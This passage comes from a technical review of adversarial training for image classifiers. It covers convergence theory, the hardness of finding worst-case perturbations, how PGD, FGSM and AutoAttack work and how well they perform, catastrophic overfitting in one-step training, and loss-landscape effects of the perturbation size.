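Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, keep the hard limit on the perturbation and address non-convexity by making the network very wide. In a wide network with random initial weights, small changes to the weights can alter the outputs a great deal, and the outputs depend almost linearly on the weights as long as the changes stay small. A convex loss is therefore nearly convex in the weights. Researchers had already used this setting, called the neural tangent kernel regime, to explain why ordinary training reaches a loss near zero.

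The convex case shows how the proof works. Let $\theta_t$ be the current parameters, $\delta_t$ the perturbation that the attack returns, $u_t$ the parameter gradient there, and $\theta^*$ the parameters with the lowest robust loss in the region that training may explore. Then

$$L(\theta_t,\delta_t)+u_t\cdot(\theta^*-\theta_t)\;\le\;L(\theta^*,\delta_t)\;\le\;\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta^*,\delta).$$

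Both inequalities hold for the same reasons as in the subgradient argument. So the loss under the attack exceeds the best robust loss by at most $u_t\cdot(\theta_t-\theta^*)$, and summing over the steps shows that the average excess becomes small. The argument does not require the attack to be good, or even to depend continuously on the parameters. Gao and colleagues took the idea from online learning, where a learner faces a new loss function in every round, possibly chosen by an adversary. They then bounded the error that arises because the network is not exactly linear.

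Their theorem covers fully connected ReLU networks with $H$ trained layers, and requires inputs of length 1 and a smooth convex loss. After each step, the procedure pulls every trained weight matrix back to within $R/\sqrt{m}$ of its starting value, where $m$ is the width. To get within $\tau$ of the best robust training loss in that region takes on the order of $R^2H^2/\tau^2$ steps and a width of at least order

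$$\frac{R^9H^{16}}{\tau^7}.$$

Halving $\tau$ multiplies this width by 128, and doubling the depth multiplies it by 65,536. The weights also hardly change. With $R=1$ and layers 1,000 units wide, the change in each matrix is less than 0.1% of its initial size.

The theorem guarantees a loss within $\tau$ of the optimum only under the attack used in training. Gao and colleagues state that the guarantee is only as strong as this attack. The theorem also covers an "attack" that returns every input unchanged, in which case it guarantees only that ordinary training reaches a low ordinary loss. With an attack that finds the true maximum, it would guarantee a nearly optimal robust loss. Of the five conditions at the start, the theorem establishes that the steps reach a low value, but it leaves open whether the attack finds the maximum.

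The result is useful only if the best robust loss in the region is also low. Gao and colleagues prove that this loss can be close to zero for two-layer networks, as long as the perturbation sets of differently labelled examples do not overlap. However, their proof generally requires a width exponential in the input dimension. *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (2020) aims to remove this dependence, and proves convergence for ReLU networks without pulling the weights back after each step.

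Robust fitting needs more capacity than ordinary fitting. Gao and colleagues show that any class of models able to fit every set of $n$ examples robustly in $d$ dimensions has a VC dimension of at least order $nd$. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Without an adversary, some classes of networks can fit $n$ examples with a VC dimension of only about $n\log n$. This is consistent with Mądry and colleagues' finding that small networks fail under PGD training although they do well in ordinary training.

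Deng, He and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries*, study the attack, which Gao and colleagues leave open. They fix the weights of a two-layer network with softplus activation, $\ln(1+e^z)$, a smooth version of the ReLU, and follow projected gradient ascent on one input, with squared loss and an $\ell_2$ limit on the perturbation. With high probability over the random weights, ascent with step size $\eta$ takes on the order of $1/\eta^2$ steps to come within order $\sqrt{\eta}$ of a local maximum on the surface of the permitted ball. The gradient does not vanish inside the ball, so the attack keeps climbing until it reaches the surface, which has no saddle points where it could get stuck.

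The assumptions limit how far this result applies in practice. The network's width $m$ must be at least of order $d^{5/2}$, which is about 17 million for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, ignoring the constant. The perturbation must be smaller than a quantity of order $1/\log^2 m$, and no permitted perturbation may make the network's output match the target exactly. Most importantly, the weights are random, so the theorem describes the attack before training has started. Deng and colleagues present it as an analysis of the initial phase. The theorem also guarantees only a local maximum, and it does not establish Mądry and colleagues' observation that local maxima have similar losses in trained networks.

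In 2023, Mianjy and Arora analysed the attack and the training together for two-layer networks of any width, starting from any weights. They assume that a linear classifier could separate the data, which limits the result because such data do not require a network. They also change the loss that the attack maximises. The usual attack maximises $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the network's output times the label. Theirs maximises the same curve reflected about the origin, $-\ln(1+e^{m})$. Both losses increase as $m$ falls, so they have the same maximisers. But at $m=10$, where the network is confident and correct, the slope of the usual loss is about 0.00005 in size and that of the reflected loss is almost 1, so the attack still has a large gradient to follow. This allowed them to prove that the attack converges and to bound the number of training steps.

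### Descent without convexity

The most general positive result requires neither great width nor separable data, but assumes that someone else has solved the inner problem. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan proved it in 2020 for any smooth loss, provided that at each step an oracle returns a perturbation whose loss is within $\kappa$ of the true maximum. Write $\ell$ for the largest rate at which the parameter gradient changes with the parameters, $\phi$ for the robust loss and $u$ for the gradient at the returned perturbation. Then

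$$\phi(\theta')\;\ge\;\phi(\theta)-\kappa+u\cdot(\theta'-\theta)-\frac{\ell}{2}\,\|\theta'-\theta\|^2 .$$

This is the inequality from the convex case with an extra term that allows for limited downward curvature. It holds for any near-maximiser the oracle returns, so it still applies when several maximisers are tied.

Since $\phi$ may have kinks, its gradient need not become small even near a minimum, as $|\theta|$ shows. Jin and colleagues therefore measure progress with a smoothed version of the robust loss, called the Moreau envelope:

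$$\phi_{\text{env}}(\theta)=\min_{\theta'}\big[\phi(\theta')+\ell\,\|\theta'-\theta\|^2\big].$$

If the envelope's gradient at a point has length $g$, then the robust loss has a generalised subgradient of length at most $g$ somewhere within distance $g/(2\ell)$ of that point. With step sizes proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$, the average of $g^2$ over $T$ steps is at most $4\ell\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is the oracle's error, plus a term that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$. For $\ell=1$ and $\kappa=0.01$, the $4\ell\kappa$ term corresponds to a $g$ of 0.2.

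This largely repairs the argument that Mądry and colleagues based on their false corollary. Individual steps may raise the robust loss, but over many steps training comes close to a stationary point. The loss there may still be high, and the theorem doesn't cover ReLU networks, because their gradients are discontinuous. The larger gap is that the theorem assumes an oracle that comes within a small $\kappa$ of the maximum, and nobody has shown that PGD does this on a trained network.

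The same paper also clarifies what a local solution of a min-max problem should be. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan define a local minimax point as one where the adversary cannot gain by a small move, and the learner cannot gain by one once the adversary has made a small adjustment in reply. A local Nash equilibrium instead requires that neither player can gain by a small move while the other stays fixed, which is the wrong requirement when the adversary moves second. For example, the loss $-\theta^2+4\theta\delta-\delta^2$ has a local minimax point at $\theta=\delta=0$ that is not a local Nash equilibrium. If $\delta$ stayed at zero, the learner could lower the loss by moving in either direction. But the adversary responds with $\delta=2\theta$, which makes the loss $3\theta^2$, so $\theta=0$ is the learner's best choice.

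Even this definition misses some true solutions. For the loss $(\theta-\delta)^2$, with $\delta$ between $-1$ and $1$, the robust loss is lowest at $\theta=0$, where $\delta=1$ is one of the worst perturbations. The parameter gradient at that pair is $-2$, so the pair isn't a stationary point for the learner. If the learner increases $\theta$ slightly, the loss falls for every $\delta$ near $1$, but it rises at $\delta=-1$. In adversarial training, gradients on individual adversarial examples therefore need not vanish at a solution, and the attack should search the whole perturbation set afresh at every step.

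### Why hardness results do not settle the matter

No efficient method can serve as such an oracle for every network, unless many other problems that look intractable are easy. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst perturbation of a ReLU network is NP-hard. This means that a method that was fast on every network would also be fast on a large class of problems for which nobody has found a fast method. A small construction shows where the difficulty comes from. Two ReLUs can compute an absolute value, so a ReLU network can represent

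$$|\delta_1|+\dots+|\delta_d|-|a_1\delta_1+\dots+a_d\delta_d|,\qquad -1\le\delta_i\le1,$$

for any whole numbers $a_1,\dots,a_d$. The maximum equals $d$ only if every $\delta_i$ is $1$ or $-1$ and the signs split the numbers into two groups with the same sum. For $3, 1, 2$ the choice $(1,-1,-1)$ works. Deciding whether such a split exists is a well-known NP-hard problem, so an attack that always found the maximum would solve it.

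Even local solutions are hard to find in general. In 2021 Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis studied smooth objectives that are neither convex in the minimising variable nor concave in the maximising one. They showed that finding a point where a small gradient step by either player changes almost nothing is PPAD-complete, which makes it as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium in a general game. They also showed that methods which can only evaluate the objective and its gradient sometimes need exponentially many evaluations. By contrast, in plain minimisation, gradient descent finds an approximately stationary point in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the accuracy required.

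This theorem does not apply directly to adversarial training. Under its constraints, one player's allowed choices depend on the other's choice, whereas in adversarial training the perturbation set does not depend on the parameters. The theorem also concerns fixed points, which both players' gradient steps leave unchanged. Adversarial training only needs parameters with a low robust loss, and the example $(\theta-\delta)^2$ shows that such parameters need not form a fixed point with any single worst perturbation.

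Attacking ReLU networks is NP-hard in general, but this only means that some networks are hard to attack. The proof uses networks that encode a number puzzle, which classifiers are not trained to do. Similarly, in ordinary training, finding the best weights is NP-hard even for some very small networks, yet gradient descent routinely brings the training loss of large ones close to zero. Charles and colleagues make a similar point about robust learning, where several hardness results exist but gradient steps quickly find robust linear classifiers on separable data.

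Adversarial training also affects how hard the inner problem is, because it changes the network. If the network's loss curves only gently within the perturbation set, strong attacks are easy to find, as the penalised method shows. But training against a weak attack could also mask the gradients, which makes the worst perturbation harder to find without removing it. Researchers cannot tell from worst-case theory which of these happens, so they have to test trained networks with stronger attacks than the one used in training, or with methods that compute the true maximum.

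## Experiments on whether attacks find the worst case

The theorem of Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan assumes an attack that comes close to the maximum loss, and only experiments can test whether PGD does this on a trained network. If a second attack reaches a higher loss, the first one fell short. Failing to reach a higher loss is weaker evidence that the first attack was good, because both may have missed the maximum.

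### How projected gradient descent works

Suppose the adversary may change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$. PGD with step size $\alpha$ then goes as follows:

1. Start from a random perturbation $\delta$ within the limits.
2. Compute the input gradient of the loss at $x+\delta$.
3. Move every pixel by $\alpha$, up or down, whichever raises the loss according to the gradient.
4. If a pixel's total change now exceeds $\epsilon$, cut it back to $\epsilon$, and keep every pixel within the range of valid image values.
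5. Return to step 2 until the steps run out.

In symbols, leaving out the limits on valid pixel values, each round is

$$\delta \;\leftarrow\; \operatorname{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\epsilon]}\big(\delta+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\delta,y))\big).$$

Clipping is the projection, since it replaces a perturbation outside the permitted set with the nearest one inside it. PGD uses the sign of the gradient because, as *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* explains, raw gradients at the original images are usually too small for efficient progress. A sign step always has the same size. FGSM is PGD with one step of size $\epsilon$ from $\delta=0$.

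For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 and $\epsilon=8$, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. Seven steps can move a pixel by 14, nearly the full width of the permitted interval. Each parameter update takes eight gradient computations, compared with two for FGSM training.

The earlier one-pixel loss, $1+\delta-32\delta^3$ for $\delta$ between $-0.25$ and $0.25$, shows that PGD's extra steps can find a higher loss than FGSM but still miss the maximum. Starting from 0, FGSM jumps to 0.25, where the loss is only 0.75. PGD with steps of 0.05 moves from 0 to 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, then alternates between the last two values. The loss at 0.10 is 1.068, almost the height of the nearest peak. But the maximum is 1.25, at $\delta=-0.25$, and PGD reaches it only from starting points below about $-0.10$. A uniformly random start falls in this region 30% of the time, so ten restarts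 would all miss the maximum about 3% of the time.

### A hundred thousand restarts

Mądry and colleagues looked for such missed peaks by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five test images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10. They continued each run until the loss stopped rising, and tested both normally and adversarially trained networks. For each image and network, the final losses clustered tightly around one value, without outliers. The losses were much lower on the adversarially trained networks.

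The runs ended at different maxima of the loss. These maxima were about as far apart as random points in the perturbation set, and the angles between them were close to 90 degrees. The loss halfway between two maxima was lower than at either, but still well above the loss at a random point. Some of the perturbations had a negative inner product with the gradient at the original image, so an attack that followed only that gradient would have moved away from them.

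They conjectured from this that no attack using only input gradients will find much higher losses than PGD does. The experiment supports the conjecture for these images, since 100,000 attempts on each found nothing better. It is weaker evidence about the true maximum, and they conceded that isolated maxima with much larger values could still exist.

Even 100,000 random starts sample a high-dimensional space sparsely. An MNIST image has 784 pixels. Suppose PGD would reach a higher local maximum of the loss from anywhere in a box that covers 98% of each pixel's permitted range. The box would fill only $0.98^{784}$ of the perturbation set, or about one part in 7.6 million, so 100,000 uniform starts would all miss it 99% of the time. Ten images are also too few to reveal a problem that affects a few per cent of a dataset.

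### Accuracy under stronger attacks

One can also attack the whole test set with increasing effort and see how far accuracy falls. Mądry and colleagues reported these figures for their PGD-trained networks in 2017:

| Dataset and limit | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, $\epsilon=0.3$ | None | 98.8% |
| | FGSM | 95.6% |
| | PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% |
| | PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% |
| | PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 90.4% |
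| | PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10, $\epsilon=8/255$ | None | 87.3% |
| | FGSM | 56.1% |
| | PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| | PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

The training attack on MNIST was a single run of 40 steps. On at least 3.9% of the test images, it missed an error that the strongest attack found. The losses could still be tightly clustered, because a tiny difference in loss can determine whether an image near the decision boundary is misclassified. The strongest attack took 50 times as many steps, so using it in training would have been very slow.

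Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified the fixed step size of PGD as one of its weaknesses. They ran 1,000 iterations of PGD with momentum at seven step sizes, on networks including those of Mądry and colleagues. In each case the loss levelled off below what their own method, Auto-PGD (APGD), reached. APGD starts with steps of $2\epsilon$, halves them when progress stalls, and resumes from the best point so far. PGD's loss can therefore level off even when another gradient method can find a perturbation with higher loss.

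The other weakness is cross-entropy, whose gradient almost vanishes when a network is very confident. Suppose the network's raw scores for three labels are 3, 1 and 0, with the first label correct. The correct label has probability 0.84, and cross-entropy multiplies the gradient of its score by $1-0.84=0.16$. If every score is ten times larger, the network gives exactly the same answers, but this factor drops to about $2\times10^{-9}$. A computer working with ordinary precision may round it to zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. Croce and Hein therefore proposed maximising

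$$-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_y$ is the score of the correct label and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. In the example this is $-2/3$ for both networks, because rescaling the scores cancels out.

Their AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as correctly classified only if it withstands all of them. Two are versions of APGD, one with cross-entropy and one that aims at particular wrong labels using a variant of the new loss. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients at all and tries random changes, keeping those that help. On networks that Mądry and colleagues had trained, the results were:

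| Attack | MNIST, $\epsilon=0.3$ | CIFAR-10, $\epsilon=8/255$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.53% | 87.14% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 90.57% | 44.75% |
| APGD, targeted | 90.57% | 44.28% |
| FAB, targeted | 93.69% | 44.75% |
| Square Attack | 88.56% | 53.10% |
| AutoAttack (all four) | 88.50% | 44.04% |

Compared with the strongest PGD results from 2017, AutoAttack lowers accuracy by 0.8 points on MNIST and 1.8 points on CIFAR-10. These differences are approximate because the networks were probably not exactly the same, judging by their accuracies on unaltered images. On MNIST, the attack that doesn't use gradients did best, which is a reason not to treat PGD as the limit of what any attacker can do.

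PGD training nevertheless held up far better than many later defences. Of the 49 deterministic models that Croce and Hein tested, 13 scored more than ten percentage points below their published robust accuracy. One CIFAR-10 model classified 89.48% of images correctly under APGD with cross-entropy but 0.00% under the targeted version, because its gradients had kept the first attack from finding errors that were still there.

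For small networks, mixed-integer linear programming can compute the exact robust accuracy, because it accounts for every permitted perturbation. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, did this for MNIST networks at $\epsilon=0.1$. A PGD-trained network had 97.66% accuracy under PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts, but its exact robust accuracy was 96.7%. For a network trained on one-step examples, the figures were 97.53% and 96.8%. So even this strong attack missed errors on up to 1% of the images. The exact computation took too long at $\epsilon=0.3$, the limit they had used in training. At that limit, Croce and Hein report a network with 93.96% accuracy under AutoAttack and a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. But its developers had trained it specifically to make such proofs possible, so the small gap may not carry over to networks trained against PGD.

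### Label leaking

One-step training can fail by much more than these few points. The FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 network scored 0.0% under PGD. Mądry and colleagues call this kind of overfitting label leaking, a term from Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio's 2016 work on adversarial training at scale.

The attack uses the correct label to compute the gradient, so the perturbation can reveal the label. In the earlier linear example, the $\ell_\infty$ attack adds $(-0.25,\,0.25)$ to every input labelled $+1$ and $(0.25,\,-0.25)$ to every input labelled $-1$. A network that learns to recognise such patterns can predict the label without using the rest of the image. It then does well on FGSM examples, possibly better than on unaltered images, but gains no protection against an attacker who uses a different pattern. At smaller $\epsilon$, Mądry and colleagues found that the loss was often linear enough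 for FGSM and PGD to find similar examples.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong and colleagues showed that one-step training can also work for a while and then collapse. They trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with $\epsilon=8/255$ and tested it with 50-step PGD and ten restarts:

| Attack used in training | Unaltered images | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
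| The same, with early stopping | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| The same, with early stopping | 70.93% | 40.38% |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% |

In catastrophic overfitting, accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to zero. This happens even on the training images, so the network has overfitted to the attack used in training rather than to those images.

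A one-step attack relies on the loss rising in the direction of the initial gradient all the way to the edge of the perturbation set. Training on the resulting examples directly lowers the loss only near the edge, where the attack lands. The network can therefore reach a low training loss even if the loss rises away from the original image and falls again before the edge. The attack then steps past the peak, and training continues on examples that are hardly adversarial.

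Huang, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*, observed this bending directly. They deliberately caused a collapse on CIFAR-10 by raising the step size to 14/255 with $\epsilon=8/255$, and plotted the average loss around groups of training images. After the collapse, the loss was highest in the middle of the perturbation set. The loss surface distorted first around the images with the largest input gradients, and was less distorted around those with the smallest.

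*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls an example abnormal if the one-step attack lowers its loss, as FGSM does in the one-pixel example above. A few abnormal examples appear before the collapse and are an early sign of it.

Researchers disagree about why random starts help. Wong and colleagues thought they help because adversarial examples need to cover the whole perturbation set, whereas FGSM from the original image changes each pixel by exactly $\epsilon$ or not at all. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tested this by making the examples in ten-step PGD training less diverse. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for the standard version, so diversity does not seem crucial. They argue instead that a random start makes the perturbation smaller on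 average, and that the linear approximation is more accurate for smaller perturbations.

The two settings in the table that collapsed are the two with the longest perturbations, which fits this explanation. If the signs of the gradient do not depend on the starting point, the root-mean-square change per pixel is $0.82\,\epsilon$ for a step of 8/255 and $0.89\,\epsilon$ for 10/255. It is exactly $\epsilon$ for 16/255, because a step of $2\epsilon$ takes every pixel to its limit from any start. FGSM from the original image also changes pixels by the full $\epsilon$.

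### Remedies and their limits

Wong and colleagues recommend a random start with a step of $1.25\,\epsilon$. If training still collapses, one can occasionally run PGD on a small batch of training images and stop training when accuracy drops. On CIFAR-10, the one-step method took about 12 minutes. PGD training with the same speed improvements took 69 minutes but was 4.6 points more robust.

A random start may only delay the problem. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that random starts fail at larger $\epsilon$. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that a random start delayed the collapse on CIFAR-10 from the 20th epoch (pass through the training data) to the 70th. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that successful runs depend on recovering from a collapse. In its experiments, FGSM training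 without random starts reached good robust accuracy when a few batches of PGD training followed each collapse.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's own remedy, GradAlign, targets the bending itself by adding a penalty to the training loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\Big[1-\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\;\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\eta$ is a uniformly random perturbation within the limits, and the cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way. If the loss is linear throughout the perturbation set, the penalty is zero and a single step finds the maximum. In the one-pixel example, the gradient reverses for 59% of the perturbations, which gives a penalty of 1.18 out of a possible 2. Minimising this penalty requires second derivatives, and Huang, Fan and colleagues put the total computation at five times that of ordinary training. They instead take smaller steps on images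 with large gradients, which adds almost no computation and also prevented the collapse in their tests.

The $\ell_\infty$ version of Shaham, Yamada and Negahban's procedure takes one step of size $\epsilon$ from the original image, which is the setting in the first row of Wong and colleagues' table. It can work when $\epsilon$ is small or training stops before a collapse, but the procedure doesn't check for one. It stops when the parameters settle, which may happen at a point where the loss on one-step examples is low but the robust loss is very high.

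### One-step training in 2025 and 2026

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, followed the collapse at much finer resolution by saving the weights every 100 batches while training an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM and $\epsilon=8/255$. The collapse came between epochs 19 and 21 in all three runs. Within 100 batches, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the directions of the training attack and of PGD fell from 0.82 to 0.00, so by then the one-step attack no longer indicated where the damaging perturbations were. Accuracy under a three-step PGD attack rose to 86%, so that attack also failed to reveal the collapse.

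Pan also kept a running average of the weights, which stayed robust throughout. Along the straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, the loss on one-step examples stayed within 7.5% of its starting value, but accuracy under ten-step PGD fell by between 69% and 77% of its starting value. The one-step loss therefore does almost nothing to keep gradient descent away from the collapsed weights or to move it off them.

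His remedy resets the weights to their running average when accuracy under ten-step PGD on 1,000 validation images falls more than eight points below its previous best. It needs an average that is still robust, and it could not rescue plain FGSM training. Pan therefore combines it with a one-step method that also penalises differences between the network's outputs on the original and altered images. In the table below, which gives accuracy under AutoAttack at $\epsilon=8/255$, LIET is a one-step method from 2025:

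| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% |
| FGSM with random start | 43.09% | 21.42% | 16.33% |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 25.37% | 17.87% |
| LIET | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% |
| Pan's method | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% |
| Multi-step PGD, averaged weights | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% |

Plain FGSM doesn't score zero here because the benchmark keeps the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy under PGD, which amounts to early stopping. The best one-step methods match multi-step training, and Pan's takes about half the time. But they also use extra loss terms and regular checks with a multi-step attack, so the table doesn't show that a single ascent step alone solves the inner problem.

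The reliability of these methods is also uncertain. Two of Pan's four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset and none did with it, but he calculates that four successes are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 53%. In one collapsed run, accuracy under PGD stayed high on the validation images while robustness on the test images disappeared, so the check would have missed the collapse. The 2025 thesis reports that penalising abnormal examples effectively eliminates catastrophic overfitting. In the benchmark that Pan uses, however, a version of this method averaged 8.74% on Tiny-ImageNet with a standard deviation of 11.65 points, which suggests that some runs failed.

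Other recent work tries to explain what the network learns when it collapses. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a planted pattern that triggers a particular answer. This is close to label leaking, with the one-step perturbation as the trigger. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that the network almost completely loses features that several classes share, but this doesn't explain why the attack stops finding the errors.

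### Measuring how well an attack has converged

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, asked how accurate the attack has to be at different stages of training. They measured this with a quantity they call FOSC, the first-order stationary condition. If $g$ is the input gradient at the current perturbation $\delta$, then for $\ell_\infty$ limits

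$$\text{FOSC}=\max_{\delta'\in S}\,g\cdot(\delta'-\delta)=\epsilon\,\|g\|_1-g\cdot\delta .$$

This is the largest further rise in loss under the linear approximation at $\delta$. It is zero when the gradient is zero or when every pixel is already at its limit in the direction that increases the loss.

In the one-pixel example, FOSC is 2.5 at the point FGSM produces, which correctly indicates that the attack has not converged. But FOSC is zero both at the true maximum, where the loss is 1.25, and at the lower peak, where the loss is about 1.07. So FOSC can be used to detect an attack that stopped too soon, but not one that converged to a lower peak. It can also be close to zero merely because the network's gradients are masked.

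Within these limits, FOSC was informative. On CIFAR-10 with $\epsilon=8/255$, examples with lower FOSC had higher losses and fooled an eight-layer network more often. When Wang and colleagues varied the step size of 20-step PGD training, the distribution of losses hardly changed, but the more robust networks had FOSC values closer to zero. Increasing the number of steps from 10 to 40 barely changed robustness.

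Accurate maximisation was unnecessary early in training. FOSC was already low at epoch 10 of 120, and higher at epochs 60 and 100. Replacing PGD with FGSM for the first 20 epochs produced a more robust final network than training on PGD throughout, and PGD also converged better late in training. The suggested explanation is that very hard examples at the start may keep a network from learning useful features. The switch to PGD probably matters, since Pan's plain FGSM runs collapsed at around epoch 20, although he used a different network and training schedule.

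They used this to stop each attack once FOSC fell below a threshold, which they lowered steadily to zero by epoch 100. Under 20-step PGD, the eight-layer network's accuracy rose from 40.02% to 42.40%. Its accuracy on unaltered images rose more, from 66.31% to 72.17%, so part of the gain may come from better classification overall. With the larger architecture of Mądry and colleagues, accuracy under 20-step PGD was 48.70%, compared with the original 45.8%. Under an attack with a different loss, it rose only from 46.8% to 47.27%.

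Wang and colleagues also prove that their method approaches a stationary point of the training robust loss, up to an error proportional to the final FOSC threshold. They assume that the loss is strongly concave in the perturbation, so a low FOSC guarantees that the perturbation is near the maximiser. But strong concavity rules out the many far-apart maxima that Mądry and colleagues found around the same image using 100,000 restarts.

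## Experiments and theory on training loss and unseen data

Even if PGD comes close to the maximum, gradient descent still has to lower the robust loss on the training set, and the resulting robustness has to generalise to new images. With large networks, gradient descent usually reaches a low robust training loss, but the robustness often doesn't generalise, and in many runs lowering the training loss further makes the network less robust on new images.

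### The loss on training images

While training their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, Mądry and colleagues recorded the cross-entropy loss on PGD examples made from the training images. The loss fell steadily on both datasets, with sharp drops on CIFAR-10 whenever they reduced the step size. They concluded that they were solving the original optimisation problem. But the loss could still level off far above the minimum, and they measured it only on the perturbations that PGD found.

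Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found stronger evidence when they repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. Tian (2025) notes in the thesis *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models* that, by the end of training, the network made almost no errors on training images under attack. That left hardly any room for improvement on the training set, at least against the attack used in training.

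### Why small networks give up

Small networks do much worse than large ones. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues started with a network that had two convolutional layers, with 2 and 4 filters, followed by a layer of 64 units, and they repeatedly doubled its size. With $\epsilon=0.3$, the smallest networks learned to give every image the same label. The final loss on PGD examples fell as the networks grew.

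When the adversary is strong, a network can have a lower training loss if it ignores the images than if it uses them. A network that assigns probability 0.1 to each of ten digits has a loss of 2.30 on every image, and no perturbation can raise it. A network whose loss under attack is 0.1 on the images where it resists the attack and 4.6 on the rest has a lower average loss only if it resists on more than about 51% of the images.

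Mądry and colleagues blamed the collapse on a lack of capacity. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) points out that removing weights from large networks can produce small robust ones. So good parameters often exist for small networks, but training directly against a fixed $\epsilon$ fails to find them.

Training can get stuck when every ReLU in a layer outputs zero on every training image. The later layers then no longer depend on the input and the earlier layers receive no gradient, so the network gives the same answer for every training image and cannot recover. Liu and colleagues observed this mostly in narrow networks trained with a large $\epsilon$. Adversarial training favours inactive units because their output doesn't change when the adversary perturbs the image.

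### A rougher surface for larger perturbations

Liu and colleagues illustrate the effect of $\epsilon$ with one parameter, one input $x=1$ and the loss $\ln(1+e^{\theta x})$. Without an adversary, the loss falls towards zero as $\theta$ decreases. An adversary who may move $x$ by $\epsilon$ chooses $1+\epsilon$ when $\theta$ is positive and $1-\epsilon$ when it is negative, so the robust loss has a kink at zero:

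| $\epsilon$ | Slope just left of $\theta=0$ | Slope just right of $\theta=0$ | Lowest robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | approaches 0 as $\theta\to-\infty$ |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | approaches 0 as $\theta\to-\infty$ |
| 1.2 | $-0.1$ | 1.1 | 0.69, at $\theta=0$ |

At $\epsilon=0.6$, gradient descent still moves in the right direction, but the slope it follows from the left of zero is much gentler. At $\epsilon=1.2$, the adversary can change the sign of the input, so the learner does best by ignoring the input. Liu and colleagues prove that the same happens to any linear classifier once $\epsilon$ is large enough.

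The jump in the slope equals $\epsilon$ in this example. In general, if $\ell$ and $M$ again bound how fast the parameter gradient changes with the parameters and with the input, the gradient of the robust loss $\phi$ satisfies

$$\|\nabla\phi(\theta)-\nabla\phi(\theta')\|\;\le\;\ell\,\|\theta-\theta'\|+2\epsilon M .$$

The second term remains no matter how close $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are, because the adversary may switch to a different perturbation between them. With a constant step size, Liu and colleagues can therefore only bound how often long gradients occur. For instance, in the limit of many steps, the probability of a gradient longer than $4\epsilon M$ is below one third.

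They tested this on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer residual network and values of $\epsilon$ up to 8/255. During the first 2,000 mini-batches, gradients were smaller with a larger $\epsilon$, the weights moved less from their initial values, and robust training error fell more slowly. During the last 2,000 mini-batches, the gradient was almost zero in ordinary training, but in adversarial training it was larger for larger $\epsilon$. The loss may still be low despite these large gradients, because its minimum may be at a kink.

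Liu and colleagues tested whether changing perturbations cause the roughness by moving the trained weights equal distances in opposite directions and attacking both resulting networks. The two sets of perturbations were almost the same for a random direction. They differed much more along the direction in which the loss curves most, and the robust error rose sharply there. One would expect this if changes in the perturbations create much of the curvature, although the experiment does not measure how much.

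Their remedy is to start training with a small $\epsilon$ and raise it gradually. With the 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under a 100-step version of APGD from 42.7% to 44.3%. Resetting the learning rate (the step size for the weights) twice and combining the three resulting networks raised accuracy more, to 49.7% with a fixed $\epsilon$ and 50.3% with a gradual increase. These accuracies are on test images, so they do not show how much the gradual increase lowered the training loss.

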